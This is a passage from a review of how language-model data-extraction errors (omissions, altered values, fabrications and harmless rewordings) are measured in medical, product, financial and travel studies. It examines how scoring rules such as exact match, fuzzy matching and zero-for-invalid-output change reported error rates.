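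Model judges can also mistake harmless extra detail for hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model judge on 138 answers that two people had judged free of hallucinations. With one prompt, the judge wrongly flagged 73 of them, or 53%. The researchers then cut each answer down to its core, removing about two thirds of the words, and the judge flagged only 32, or 23%. Harmless elaboration was therefore a major cause of the false alarms, but not the only one.

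Researchers disagree about whether to give a judge the source. Zhang withholds it because a judge that cannot read a scanned page, or receives only part of the text, may wrongly report a fabrication. Zhang's judge therefore receives only the question, the reference answer and the response, and has to treat the reference as correct. Fatyanosa and colleagues instead suggest giving judges the patient's record, based on the weight-loss answers.

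Both are reasonable for different decisions. A judge doesn't need the document to recognize that 1358000 and 1,358,000 are the same number, and reading it would only add ways to go wrong. It may need the document to identify an unsupported addition, because the reference may not cover it. Zhang's objection is also weaker when the model being tested received plain text. In SOB, a judge could read the same character-recognition output or transcript as the model, so it would not be given a page it could not open.

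The web test in Earn an Honest Dollar provides some direct evidence that a judge with the source can check single values. GPT-6 Luna read each page along with a value that a model or service had extracted from it. It caught 38 of 49 values given for absent fields and rejected none of 47 correct ones. Many of the wrong values were decoys copied from the page, which a source search would have passed. A second checker, Jev, caught only 23 of the 49 and missed all six cases in which a recipe's resting, cooking or total time was given as its preparation time. The test is too small to establish a general detection rate, but it suggests that the choice of judge matters most when the wrong value is close in meaning to the right one.

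Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, used a similar check to choose which extracted facts people should review first when there is no time to review them all. A model read the source and a candidate fact, without the answer key, and decided whether the source supported the fact. In simulated reviews on two held-out sets of documents, adding this check improved the results in three of four configurations on each set. It didn't help in every configuration, partly because a review list that already consists mostly of errors leaves little room for improvement.

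An evaluator can judge equivalence and support separately. The judge first compares the output with the reference value and lists anything missing, changed or added. It then checks only the changes and additions against the source, to see whether the source states them about the right person or item. The comparison alone would show that "Scale of one to seven" has lost its labels, and the source check would show that the added "American" is unsupported.

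## How often do models fabricate, alter or omit values?

Researchers who sort extraction errors by kind usually find that omitted values and values taken incorrectly from the source are each more common than fabricated ones. Most of the evidence comes from medical research and hospital records, and the rates depend heavily on how each study defines its categories.

### Omissions in data from clinical trials

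The largest count concerns meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of many trials. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 on 58 trial reports about hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The models extracted statistical results, assessments of each trial's quality and basic facts such as who took part. Li and colleagues tried a general prompt, a request to the model to review its own answer, a merger of all three models' answers, and prompts tailored to each medical topic. These are the errors from all of the tests together:

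| Error | Count | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 19,470 | 87.8% |
| Incorrect value | 2,296 | 10.3% |
| Overgeneralised | 267 | 1.2% |
| Incorrect unit | 163 | 0.7% |

The percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a model omits a value. A value that every model missed under every prompt also counts many times.

Some of the omissions probably come from the instructions. The answer key held only the measurements that six published meta-analyses had used, but the general prompt asked for relevant data without naming those measurements. The tailored prompts named them, such as bone density at the hip and spine, and recall rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

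The study gives no separate figure for fabrication. Li and colleagues define "hallucinated" as a value that the original text does not contain or justify, but Gemini assigned the error labels without that text, using only the extracted and reference values. The "hallucinated" label also covers all three kinds of error in the table other than missing values. One of their examples is a misplaced value, with the whole trial's figure of 10% men given for an intervention group that had 5%. An "overgeneralised" answer, such as "randomized" for "1:1 computer-generated list", loses detail but invents nothing.

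Two people checked 900 of the labels, and Gemini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time. Like Gemini, they compared the output with the key, and they used only the labels "correct", "missing" and "hallucinated". Their check supports the count of missing values but can't show how many of the wrong values were invented. Even if all 2,726 wrong values were invented, omissions would still outnumber fabrications seven to one.

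In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies behind Japan's sepsis guidelines, and treated fabrication as a separate class. Two reviewers compared every output with data that the guideline's working group had extracted by hand, and a third settled disagreements. When the researchers found a mistake in the human data, they checked the publication and corrected the reference data so that correct outputs were not marked wrong.

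They call a value missing if the document contains it and the model did not extract it. Incorrect values include those from the wrong treatment group, population or time point. Fabricated values are false data that the reviewers considered hallucinations. Adding up the three models' results from the first session with the original prompt gives these rates:

| Error | Background, such as study design (1,512 values) | Outcomes, such as deaths (624 values) |
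|---|---|---|
| Missing | 74 (4.9%) | 224 (35.9%) |
| Incorrect | 64 (4.2%) | 17 (2.7%) |
| Fabricated | 14 (0.9%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Other | 12 (0.8%) | 5 (0.8%) |

The models fabricated background values and outcomes at almost the same rate. But fabrications made up 8.5% of the background errors and only 2% of the outcome errors, because the models omitted so many outcomes. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that the models were about four times as likely to fabricate background values.

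Error counts also differed greatly between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 11 of the 14 fabricated background values and 136 of the 224 missing outcomes. When it was prompted to review its answer, those figures fell to 1 and 73. With the same prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet's missing outcomes rose from 26 to 41.

The reviewers were stricter about outcomes than about background. They counted a background value as free of error if about 80% of its information was correct, so an answer could omit a detail or two without being listed as an error in the table. Oami and colleagues do not explain how the reviewers distinguished invented numbers from misread ones.

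### When wrong values outnumber missing ones

Researchers at the UK Health Security Agency found a different pattern. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, extracted 173 values from 24 articles about measures against COVID-19, such as mass testing and lockdowns. A search step picked out passages from each article, and Llama 3-70B extracted the values from them. Two reviewers compared the results with data from an earlier published review and agreed on a category for each:

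| Category | Values | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 72 | 42% |
| Minor error | 48 | 28% |
| Major error | 37 | 21% |
| Missing | 8 | 4.6% |
| Not stated in the article | 6 | 3.5% |
| Hallucination | 2 | 1.2% |

Major errors are almost four times as common as missing values and hallucinations combined, and missing values outnumber hallucinations. A major error misrepresents the data badly enough to harm the review, for instance by listing an intervention that the study did not evaluate. Of the 37 major errors, 21 are in the fields for interventions and outcomes.

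The reviewers' comments suggest that many of these values were misplaced. The model sometimes took interventions and outcomes from an article's introduction or its discussion of future work, and sometimes gave the date a manuscript was submitted or accepted as the study period. Simmons and colleagues count a value as a hallucination only if it has no source in the article, so their low rate does not rule out a lot of false content. One reviewer described the model as "responding with everything it could find". Such a model will rarely leave a field empty, which may be why so few values were missing.

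The reviewers also decided whether each output was acceptable, meaning good enough to use if a person checked it. They rejected every major error and hallucination, and every missing value that a person could have found. They accepted minor errors that a human reviewer might reasonably make, such as a misspelling, a small difference in wording or a small missing part of a phrase. They judged 118 outputs (68%) acceptable, including 46 that were not fully accurate.

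Those 46 minor errors include both faithful variants and small losses of content, such as "a city in Scotland" for Glasgow. Whether that loss matters depends on the review. For example, a table of studies by country would not need the city.

In a separate test of consistency, Simmons and colleagues did distinguish content from wording. They extracted 116 fields ten times each, recording a "value error" if the information changed between runs, for example from 10 participants to 11, and a "voice error" if only the wording or layout changed. For 47 fields (41%), all ten runs were consistent. The two labels correspond closely to altered values and faithful variants. However, the test compares runs with each other, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would pass.

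### Close to the source but different in meaning

Doctors checked a much larger sample in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), which released structured data from 300,720 hospital discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted the data wherever simple rules were not enough. Three doctors compared samples of the models' output side by side with the original text. They used no answer key, so a correct value could not look wrong just because it was worded differently from the key.

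They reviewed 171 cases for each of ten sections, such as medications and medical history, and made 13,744 judgments about single items:

| Label | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 231 (1.7%) | Insulin is in the summary but not in the extracted medication list |
| Incorrect attribute or classification | 157 (1.1%) | One tablet of furosemide, to be taken once, becomes one per day |
| Clinically altered meaning | 42 (0.3%) | A calcium tablet has the wrong figure as its dose |
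| Fabrication | 14 (0.1%) | "Stents x2" becomes coronary artery stents |
| Incorrect boundaries | 10 (0.1%) | The extracted passage stops before a suspected bowel obstruction |
| Ambiguous | 992 (7.2%) | "40-80 mg" becomes a strength of 40–80 mg and a dose of 80 mg |

An item has a clinically altered meaning if its text is close to the source but its meaning differs in a way that would affect a clinical reader. For example, the summary lists the calcium tablet as "500 mg(1,250mg)" with 400 units of vitamin D. The model correctly recorded strengths of 500 mg and 400 units but gave the dose as 1,250 mg, which is probably the weight of the calcium carbonate that supplies the 500 mg of calcium. Every number in the output occurs in the source, so a text search would accept them. A doctor reading the record could think that the patient takes two and a half times as much calcium as they do.

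The distinction between the labels is small. Adding "coronary" to "stents" also changes the text only slightly but would matter to a clinician. The doctors called it a fabrication because the summary does not give the stents' location. Adding "American" to "country music artist" is the same kind of error. Changing a single dose of furosemide, a drug that makes the body pass more water, to a daily dose is arguably more dangerous than the calcium error, although the doctors classed it as an incorrect attribute.

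Schwethelm and colleagues call fabrications and altered meanings critical failures and note that they are rare, with 56 in total. If incorrect attributes also count as alterations, the models altered 199 items, or 1.4%. That figure includes some items that were only in the wrong category, but it is a better estimate of how often a true statement became a false one.

The doctors marked an item "ambiguous" when the source did not settle whether it was right. The two medication sections account for 939 of the 992 ambiguous cases. Many notes left out a drug's strength, and one doctor routinely marked those items as ambiguous while the others approved them. Schwethelm and colleagues exclude ambiguous items when they calculate accuracy, which ranges from 92.2% to 99.8% across the sections. Excluding them is reasonable, but it removes almost a quarter of the judgments on discharge medications, so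 the 97.2% accuracy for that section applies only to the clearer items.

### What "partially correct" hides

Some studies give full credit to answers that are only partly right. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drug companies Bayer and Roche extracted details of animal experiments from old toxicology reports. Bayer used GPT-5.4 to fill 44 fields from 244 reports, and Roche used GPT-4.1 to fill ten fields from 202. A model judge compared the extracted values with expert-curated ones and marked each extracted value correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers then counted partially correct values as true positives, the same as correct ones.

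Bayer's instructions to the judge show what can pass:

| Reference value | Output | What the credit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Oral gavage | Oral | Loss: only "gavage" shows that the animals received the substance through a tube |
| 28 days | 32 days | Altered value |
| 22–25 | 19–24 | Altered value, accepted because the ranges overlap |

The last rule would also accept "25 to 35" when the correct value is "15 to 35 years", which is the altered age range in SOB's appendix. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues do not report how many values were partially correct, so readers can't subtract those values from the scores.

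Their false positives also combine fabrications, such as "fasted" where the report gives no information about fasting, with alterations, such as one brand of animal feed in place of another.

Omissions are easier to see, because only an empty answer counts as a false negative. For the anaesthetic given before blood sampling, Roche's recall was 100%, so the model never left the field empty when the key had a value, but precision was only 73%. In both of Roche's anaesthesia fields, the model often confused anaesthetics with the drugs used to kill the animals. At Bayer, the field for the animal supplier's country had a recall of 35.5% and a precision of 93.4%, so the errors there were mostly omissions. Whether a model mostly omits values or mostly gives false ones can thus depend on the field.

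Bayer's prompt calls for an unsupported value in one field, as it instructs the model to assume that dogs were beagles if the report does not name the strain. A correct guess then counts as a successful extraction, though the instruction may be sensible for filling a database. Bayer's scores for many other fields combine the model's output with values already in the company's database, so they do not measure the model alone.

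### How far the categories line up

Omissions outnumber fabrications in four of the five studies, and the toxicology study does not allow the comparison. The three studies that count fabrications separately can be set side by side, with the sepsis figures again taken from the first session and original prompt:

| Study | Values judged | Missing | Wrong or altered | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
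| Oami and colleagues | 2,136 | 298 (14.0%) | 81 (3.8%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Simmons and colleagues | 173 | 8 (4.6%) | 37 (21.4%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 13,744 | 231 (1.7%) | 199 (1.4%) | 14 (0.1%) |

The third column of figures covers incorrect data for the first study, major errors for the second, and altered meanings plus incorrect attributes for the third. These categories match only roughly, but in all three studies wrong or altered values are at least four times as common as fabricated ones. A check for invented content alone would miss most of the false values.

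"Missing" has the most consistent meaning across the studies, but only for values that are missing altogether; they classify partial losses differently. Li and colleagues call them "overgeneralised" and therefore count them as hallucinated, Simmons and colleagues count them as minor errors, and Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count them as partially correct. The sepsis study does not count small losses from background values as errors. Every study therefore understates loss if loss includes dropped details.

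Faithful variants cause less trouble here than in exact match, because all five studies accept at least some differences of wording.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The hospital study supplies 86% of the judgments in the table, so the fabrication rate pooled across all three rows, about 0.2%, mostly reflects how two Gemini models handle discharge summaries. It is weak evidence of how often models fabricate values when extracting trial results scattered across the text and tables of a long paper.

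The error rate also depends on whether items or whole records are counted. In the hospital study, 95.2% of the extracted items of medical history were correct, but only 72.8% of patients' histories had no errors. The second figure is lower because a history can contain many items, and each additional item is another chance for an error.

A type of error can make up a larger share of one system's errors than of another's even when it occurs less often. *ArticleMiner* (2026), a paper on extracting data from scientific publications, compares its own system with ordinary prompting, using the same model on the same tables. The new system made 1,721 errors, of which 92.1% (about 1,585) were omissions, while ordinary prompting produced 2,697, of which 75.5% (about 2,036) were omissions. On two other sets of tables, most of the new system's errors were extra values.

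The rules for scoring a failed response can also change the reported proportions of each error type. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a test on handwritten prescriptions, counts every field as missed if the output doesn't fit the required format. A model that often gets the format wrong would therefore seem to omit many values. The benchmark also divides fabrications into three groups by severity, since an invented drug could injure a patient and an invented clinic address probably would not.

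Measured error rates also depend on how hard auditors look for errors and how strictly they confirm them. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write clinical notes from consultations. Its targeted search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions were confirmed, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If omissions had been confirmed at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class of confirmed errors. The published proportions of omissions and fabrications partly reflect how the auditors treated doubtful cases.

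### Newer models

Most of the models in the five studies are now outdated. Oami and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2024, Llama 3-70B is from the same year, and Li and colleagues finished in April 2025. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also old. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are more recent, though neither is a current leading model. In the sections that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite handled in the hospital study, there were 228 omissions (2.0%) and 12 fabrications (0.1%) in 11,590 judgments, so omissions outnumber fabrications for that model too.

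Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. A surgical resident compared 384 values from each model with a reference that the resident had also helped to check:

| Model | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
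|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 328 (85.4%) | 31 (8.1%) | 25 (6.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 326 (84.9%) | 37 (9.6%) | 21 (5.5%) |

Here, "partially correct" answers, such as a correct average without its range or a count without its percentage, do not count as correct. Vivekanantha and colleagues attribute most errors to omitted minor details, but they do not count hallucinations separately from other incorrect values. They also report that at least one model was fully correct for 365 values (95.1%), but the categories in their results add up to 339 (88.3%).

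Larger models may fabricate less than smaller ones. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers about cancer research papers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a few. With none in 75 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The study puts additions that the paper supports but the experts did not mention in a separate category, so they don't count as hallucinations.

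Alterations remain a problem in related tasks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines answers to questions about heart treatment. Of 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed, about two thirds changed a numerical threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were invented attributions.

Models fabricate values much more often when the source does not contain the answer. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to match medical terms in clinical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Without retrieval, between 12% and 14% of its codes did not exist, even when it was given the exact terms to match. With retrieval, that rate fell to zero, but most of its codes were still wrong.

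## How far do error rates move when faithful variants are accepted?

Most of the medical studies accepted some differences in wording before counting errors, so they don't show how much higher their error rates would have been under a stricter rule. Two 2026 studies measured the difference by scoring the same outputs under a strict rule and a looser one. The looser rule removed 23% of the apparent failures on product listings and 96% in one test on financial text.

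### Product listings

Dwivedi and Soni took 200 products from MAVE, a public dataset of product pages with labelled attributes. They chose 40 each from electronics, clothing, home, sports and food. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the brand, colour, size and material of every product under four different prompts, which gives 6,400 values. They scored each value by exact match, ignoring case and surrounding spaces, and by fuzzy matching with a pass mark of 80.

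| Model | Exact match | Fuzzy matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.109 |

The paper labels these scores F1, but they equal the share of values that each rule accepted. Exact match rejected 3,172 values, and fuzzy matching accepted 737 of those, or 23.2%. Accepting them lowered the failure rate over all 6,400 values from 49.6% to 38.0%.

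Dwivedi and Soni call the 737 values "semantically correct" and the 23.2% a noise rate for MAVE's answer key. They say in their introduction that they will check rejected values against the product text, but their formula for the noise rate compares the output only with the reference value, and counts it as semantically correct if the fuzzy matcher passes it. The 23.2% therefore measures how much looser the fuzzy matcher is than the rule that rejected the values. The same matcher would pass "American country music artist" and "25 to 35" from SOB's appendix. The 23.2% is also a share of the failures, not of the answer key, and the 737 values make up only 11.5% of everything the models returned.

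The evidence that the 737 are correct is that Dwivedi and Soni read 50 of them and judged all 50 to be right. If the 50 were a random sample and the judgments were sound, at most about 6% of the 737 would be wrong. But the paper describes the 50 as representative, not random, and doesn't say whether the readers looked at the product text. Each of the 800 product fields also went through eight runs, so the same "Matte Black" can appear up to eight times among the 737.

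Of the eight pairs printed in the paper, two differ only in form: "Queen size" for "Queen" and "65-Inch" for "65 inches". The other six change a unit or add words, so a reader can tell whether they are right only by checking the listing.

Dwivedi and Soni also argue from the agreement between the two rules. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is 0.769, and they take this as a sign that fuzzy matching picks up genuinely correct variants. It can't be, because every value that passes exact match also passes fuzzy matching. The rules disagree on the 737 values and nowhere else, so kappa follows from the counts:

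observed agreement = 1 − 737 ÷ 6,400 = 0.885

chance agreement = 0.504 × 0.620 + 0.496 × 0.380 = 0.501

kappa = (0.885 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) = 0.77

Kappa would be exactly the same if all 737 values were wrong.

The kappa for brand is 0.000, which the paper attributes to the rules agreeing on every brand. But if both rules had accepted every brand, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Kappa is zero when fuzzy matching accepts every brand and exact match rejects some, so the models' perfect brand score under fuzzy matching is partly due to the looser matching rule.

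Dwivedi and Soni describe 23.2% as a lower bound on the correct answers that exact match misses. But they acknowledge in their limitations that the matcher also accepts some errors, so the figure could equally be too high.

Even the looser rule leaves 2,435 failures, of which 953 concern material, 904 size and 578 colour. Some may be due to gaps in the key or rewordings that the matcher missed. Low scores prompted the study. First trials on MAVE gave about 0.50, while *ExtractGPT*, an earlier paper, had reported about 0.91 with GPT-4 on other product datasets. Fuzzy matching closes about 0.12 of the 0.41 gap. The rest must have other causes, such as the models, the data or the key.

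Dwivedi and Soni's main result is that changing the scoring rule moves the score about 23 times as much as changing the model does (0.121 versus 0.005). The abstract gives the same two numbers but puts the ratio at five. The ratio depends heavily on which models are tested. Dwivedi and Soni deliberately picked two inexpensive models of similar ability, and replacing either with a much weaker one would have lowered the ratio.

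### What three worked examples taught Gemini

The scores for each prompt show a less obvious effect of strict scoring. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they were:

| Prompt | Exact match | Fuzzy matching |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.493 | 0.618 |
| Instruction with three labelled products | 0.556 | 0.639 |
| Instruction with a JSON schema | 0.498 | 0.615 |
| Instruction with definitions of the attributes | 0.505 | 0.618 |

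Adding three labelled products to the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised Gemini's exact-match score by 0.063 but its fuzzy score by only 0.021. With 800 values per prompt, that is about 50 more exact matches and 17 more fuzzy ones. The gain is therefore two thirds smaller under fuzzy matching, most likely because the examples showed Gemini how MAVE's labels are worded. Adding attribute definitions raised the exact-match score by 0.012 and left the fuzzy score unchanged. The examples hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores under either rule.

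Gemini may have learned more than format from the examples. If the labelled products each list one colour, a model can infer that the field is for the main colour, which makes "Purple" a better answer than "Purple and silver". Fuzzy matching accepts both, so it doesn't measure that improvement. A company that needs database values in MAVE's style would also get the full benefit of the examples. But a developer who saw only the exact-match column could easily believe that the examples had made Gemini much better at finding information in the listing.

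### Section numbers in financial filings

A single formatting habit can account for nearly all of a model's apparent errors. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tests whether a common kind of fine-tuning damages skills it does not target. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about company filings. In the extraction test, the model had to return a company's stock ticker, the section of the filing and the filing date from 160 synthetic passages in the style of such filings.

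Yuan's scorer puts each output into the first of four categories that fits:

| Category | Rule for the extraction test | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Format break | Not valid JSON with the required fields | Structural failure |
| Pass | Matches the key exactly | Correct value |
| Surface form | Matches only after normalisation, such as "1" for "Item 1" | Faithful variant |
| Semantic error | Does not match even after normalisation | Content error |

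At a checkpoint partway through the first training run, 88 of the 160 outputs matched exactly, for an accuracy of 0.550. Normalising the section identifiers turned 69 of the 72 failures into matches and raised accuracy to 0.981. Over eight training runs, normalisation raised the average accuracy at that stage from 0.616 to 0.988. Before this training, the model had scored 0.975 with normalisation, so it had lost no ability to extract. It had started to leave out the word "Item", which Yuan would have reported as a collapse in extraction if the scorer had been strict. The habit was temporary, and surface-form differences fell from 37% of outputs at that checkpoint to 9% at the end of training.

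Several features of the test make the effect unusually large. All three fields have to match for an output to pass, so one that omits "Item" fails even if its ticker and date are correct. The passages are also synthetic, and every one uses the same convention.

The normalisation rule looks safe for this task. It keeps the number and any letter after it, so "Item 1A" becomes "1A" and stays distinct from "1". In an American annual report, Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A its risks. The rule would be less safe on quarterly reports, where Item 1 covers the accounts in Part I and lawsuits in Part II. Yuan chose the rule before the eight runs but after pilot versions of the first two, so the average, which includes six runs that had no pilot, is better evidence than the striking result from the first run.

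In another of Yuan's tests, the model had to sort questions into five categories. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6% even though the same scorer accepted surface-form differences, so the decline was real. The model chose wrong categories more often and sometimes made up new ones, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Yuan counts the made-up labels as format breaks, though they resemble fabrications at least as much.

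### SOB's "incorrect" values

Singh and colleagues report Value Accuracy between 0.693 and 0.830 on text records and conclude that 17–31% of values are "incorrect despite valid structure". But some of the failing values shown in their appendix are faithful variants, which contradicts this conclusion. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that the metric penalises "United States" where the key has "USA". They do not report how many failures are of this kind.

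The range includes structural failures too, because SOB gives every value in a broken record a zero. Two other metrics in the results make it possible to separate these. One is the share of outputs that fit the schema, and the other, Path Recall, is the share of expected fields that are present. Subtracting each score from the one before it splits the reference fields into four groups. The table does this for the best model on each kind of source and for the weakest model on text:

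| What happened to the reference fields | Text, GLM-4.7 | Text, GPT-OSS-20B | Image, Gemma-4-31B | Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole output was invalid | 2.8% | 14.2% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| The field was missing from a valid output | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| The value differed from the key | 13.7% | 16.0% | 29.1% | 57.9% |
| The value matched exactly | 83.0% | 69.3% | 67.2% | 23.7% |

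The row for differing values also contains some matching values that SOB discounted because the output had too many or too few fields.

Error rates range from 17% to 25% among models whose outputs fit the schema more than 97% of the time, as the lowest Value Accuracy in that group is 0.754. Singh and colleagues give the range for these models as 17–31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, whose outputs fit the schema only 85.8% of the time. Almost half of that 31% comes from invalid outputs. On values that differ from the key, GPT-OSS-20B is only 2.3 points worse than GLM-4.7.

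Faithful variants can only be in the row for differing values, and nothing published shows what share of that row they make up. If the share were 23%, as in the product listings, GLM-4.7 would have real errors in about 10.5% of fields; if it were 96%, as in Yuan's first run, the figure would be 0.6%. Neither share can be applied to SOB, because its fields and key are different. The calculation shows only that a gap of 13.7% is compatible with both a fairly error-prone model and a very accurate one.

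The mismatches are concentrated in some records. GLM-4.7 reproduced the whole key in 52.6% of text records, so about three in ten values differed in its other valid outputs. One free-text field in a short record, such as the sentence of reasoning about the two film directors, could produce that rate, but so could ordinary errors.

### Meeting transcripts

The best score on meeting transcripts in SOB is only 23.7%, and it is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues attribute it mainly to length, since a transcript averages 7,373 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 919 for a text record. Length probably matters, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the image records are the shortest, at 527 tokens, and the best score on them is still well below the best on text.

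The wording of the key is another likely cause. Many questions about the meetings ask for decisions and tasks that people discussed loosely, so an annotator had to choose the wording. In the record for one 1,675-utterance meeting, the reference values include "Utterance level" for the granularity of the data and "Write baseline for prototype" for a task. The answers "per utterance" and "Write the prototype's baseline" would probably be faithful to the meeting, but both would score zero.

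SOB's comparison of lists by position adds to the problem, because tasks from a meeting have no natural order. It is also a matter of judgment which remarks count as tasks. If a model lists more of them than the annotator did, SOB scales down the score for the whole record:

multiplier = (F1 of the field addresses ÷ 0.90)², up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the key has ten values, and a model reproduces all ten but adds two extra tasks with two fields each. Ten of its 14 addresses are in the key, so F1 is 0.833 and the multiplier is 0.857. The record scores 0.857 even if someone in the meeting did agree to both tasks.

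No model reproduced the whole answer key for more than about one of the 115 transcripts. People who read the same transcripts and wrote their own answers might well do no better under exact match, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. The fall from 83.0% on text to 23.7% on meetings therefore reflects both a harder task and a key that is harder to match word for word. The meeting results also include real errors, such as the altered age range and the lost figure of 30 minutes shown in the appendix.

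### Structural failure in ExtractBench

Rewording has little to do with the very low score in ExtractBench, because the field-specific rules of Ferguson and colleagues already accept many faithful variants. Even so, only 844 of 18,516 fields passed, or 4.6%, when six models each processed 35 documents. Combining the number of valid outputs for each document type with the size of its schema shows where the rest went:

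| Outcome | Fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output was invalid | 16,642 | 89.9% |
| The field failed in a valid output | 1,030 | 5.6% |
| The field passed | 844 | 4.6% |

Most of the loss comes from seven financial filings with 369 fields each, for which no model produced a valid output. Without them, the pass rate is 28.0%. In 20 of the 42 attempts at these filings, a stray comma before a closing brace made the output invalid. Those 20 outputs cover 7,380 fields, or 40% of the benchmark's total, and all of these fields score zero even if the figures are right. A short program could delete the commas so that the evaluators could score the values.

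Another 20 outputs failed because Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, so the two Claude models never processed the loan agreements. These failures matter to a customer but are not extraction errors.

Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with constrained decoding, in which the providers enforce the schema. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% and the pass rate from 4.6% to 3.0%, partly because all the providers rejected the schema for résumés. GPT-5's pass rate on loan agreements also fell, from 86.9% to 70.0%.

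Ferguson and colleagues report that 72.9% of fields in valid outputs passed. They warn against reading this as the models' true accuracy, because valid outputs tend to come from easier cases, with simpler schemas and shorter answers. GPT-5, for example, has the highest accuracy on valid outputs (80.4%), but only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid, and ten of those were for loan agreements, the easiest type of document. The values in the failed outputs might therefore be less accurate, even if their format were repaired.

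The 72.9% is also hard to reconcile with the other counts. The 107 valid outputs have 1,874 schema fields in total, and 844 passes out of 1,874 is 45%. A rate of 72.9% implies a denominator of about 1,158 fields, so it apparently excludes several hundred fields that count as failures in the overall pass rate. Ferguson and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In their review of earlier benchmarks, Singh and colleagues cite the 4.6% as the share of fields that leading models get right. They don't mention that nine tenths of the fields were in invalid outputs, so a reader would probably think the models misread almost everything.

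### Abbreviated names and wrong times

Some studies define errors to include both fabricated values and faithful reformatting. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026 workshop) examines an AI travel agent that receives a correct list of flights and has to present it to the user. The study covers 50 queries and four ways of delivering the list. When the model rewrote the list itself, in any of three formats, it corrupted 11–13% of the cells.

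Hoang calls this "structured hallucination" and gives wrong times, abbreviated names and truncated rows as examples. A traveller with a wrong departure time could miss the flight. Shortening "United Airlines" to "United" would do no harm, and a truncated list omits some flights but is accurate about the rest. A traveller cannot work out how often the times are wrong from a single rate that covers all three.

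The scoring rule makes the rate even harder to interpret. Both studies give a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, no matter how many of its values are correct (Hoang, 2026, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*). With 50 queries for each format, six tables with missing rows would produce a corruption rate of 12% even if every value the user saw was correct.

The later study shows how much this rule matters. It compares an agent that rewrites the flight list at every turn of a conversation with one that leaves filtering and display to ordinary software. Hoang works at AwardWise, the company that runs the second version. The scorer normalises values before comparing them, which should remove some harmless differences. These are the results for 339 turns with each version:

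| Measure | Model rewrites the list | Software delivers the list |
|---|---|---|
| Turns fully correct | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Average share of values correct, without the zero rule | 82.7% | 98.2% |

The gap is 46.6 points on the first measure and 15.5 on the second. In separate tests with tables of different sizes, Hoang examined all 99 turns that the rewriting agent failed. In 96 of them, every row shown was a real flight, but the agent had left rows out or included rows the user had not asked for. For example, it showed 55 of 74 matching flights. These failures are mostly losses and selection errors, so "hallucination" describes them poorly.

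Hoang defends the zero rule by arguing that a flight missing from the table is a booking the user never learns about. That is a good reason to count omissions, but not to count them as corrupted values. The more lenient measure has the opposite problem. It compares only rows that appear in both tables, so it gives the list of 55 flights a perfect score.

In 25 of 943 tables, the agent also garbled a flight number or dropped part of one, for instance turning "BR62" into "BR68". Checking the number of rows would not reveal such a change, because the table still has the right length.

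## Can the scoring method change which model looks best?

The scoring method can rank a worse model first. This matters because people who choose a model from a leaderboard usually care more about the order than about the exact error rates. Adding the same number of false errors to every model would not change the order, but models differ in how often they reword correct values, so a scorer that counts rewording as an error adds more false errors to some models' counts than to others'. A scorer may also overlook more of one model's errors than another's.

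### How a ranking can reverse

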